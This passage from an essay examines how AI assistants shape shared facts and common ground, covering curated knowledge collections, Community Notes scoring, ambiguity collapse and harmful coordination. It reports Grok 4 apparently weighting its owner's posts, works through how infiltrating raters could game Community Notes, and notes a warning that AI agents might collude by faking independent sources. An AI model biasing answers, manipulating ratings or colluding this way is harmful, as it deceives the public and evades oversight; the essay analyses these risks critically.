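If everyone gets the same facts, whoever chooses those facts has more power. Marchal and colleagues admit that central moderation of shared knowledge is fraught, partly because standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. They suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections vetted by groups of libraries, universities and cultural organisations. This would spread control across many institutions, but they would still have to decide, for example, which account of a disputed border to include.

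Companies can already influence the answers their AI systems give. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) cites reports that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts when users asked about divisive subjects. An assistant that did this for everyone could be consistent, but it would still give Musk's opinions special weight.

Governments can use their buying power for the same purpose. The American order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, which was inaccurate. But how much bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, and a company that wants a federal contract now has a reason to avoid addressing it. The list may therefore undermine the order's own demand for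 truth.

X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, which gives outsiders some protection. De and colleagues, for example, ran the scoring program themselves. But X still sets the threshold and decides whose ratings count. In the 2022 version, filters removed about half of all raters. They excluded raters who often differed from the program's provisional verdicts and people who had written poorly rated notes. This may protect quality, but it can also exclude people who disagree for good reasons.

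Organised groups could also manipulate the ratings. Suppose 10 of the 80 raters who like note A first spend months rating other notes as the 20 opponents would. The program would then sort the raters into camps of 70 and 30, and a third of the smaller camp would approve of A. Note A's level after removing viewpoint would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. With 20 infiltrators it would reach 0.75, ahead of note B. Few people would have the patience for this, but software would make it easier, so the system depends on keeping fake accounts out.

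### When vagueness is useful

Some disagreements are about what words mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, and a yes-or-no answer hides the fact that someone has to judge whether it counts.

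A model can do harm by defining a term differently for different people. If it explains "equality" to Ana as equal treatment and to Ben as equal opportunity, they may believe they agree when they don't. Their conversation would then be what Stalnaker calls defective, because they would be taking different things for granted.

Giving everyone the same definition can also do harm. The slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people angry about debt, housing and wages because it didn't commit them to a programme. Diplomats leave clauses open so that governments with different interests can sign. Neighbours may all support "protecting the shore" when some want a wall and others want dunes. If an assistant tells them all that the phrase means a wall, those who prefer dunes may leave before anyone has discussed a compromise.

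Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe research in which researchers had several models apply an earlier set of Anthropic's principles to the same scenarios. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what benefited humanity. The researchers wanted to refine the rules or constrain how models interpret them, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign of reasonable moral differences. More consistent answers would hide those differences without resolving them.

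This objection is strong for words such as "equality" but weak for questions such as whether a tsunami warning is in force. For a contested term, an assistant could give everyone the same account of its possible meanings. But people who read that account may discover that they want different things, which can end a useful vagueness. The Minnesota coalition ISAIAH survived open disagreement over abortion, but its members had spent years learning to work together. A new movement may need a vague slogan to bring people to its first meeting.

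### Coordination that harms other people

Common ground also helps people whose cooperation harms others. Companies that want to fix prices face a problem like Ana and Ben's, because each will raise its price only if it is confident that the others will too. Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents might collude by producing content that seems to come from several independent sources.

In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Within a year, average prices had risen 15% to 20%. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard concluded that publishing the prices had probably helped the firms coordinate, because each could now see when a rival undercut it.

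One option is for AI systems to share facts about the world, such as a tsunami warning, but not facts about what competitors are doing. This rule works for many public emergencies but not for a limit on AI development, because each company would need to see whether its rivals were complying. The same monitoring could help companies delay a cheaper product or keep prices high, so the public would need to be able to tell whether they had agreed to limit AI development or to avoid competing.
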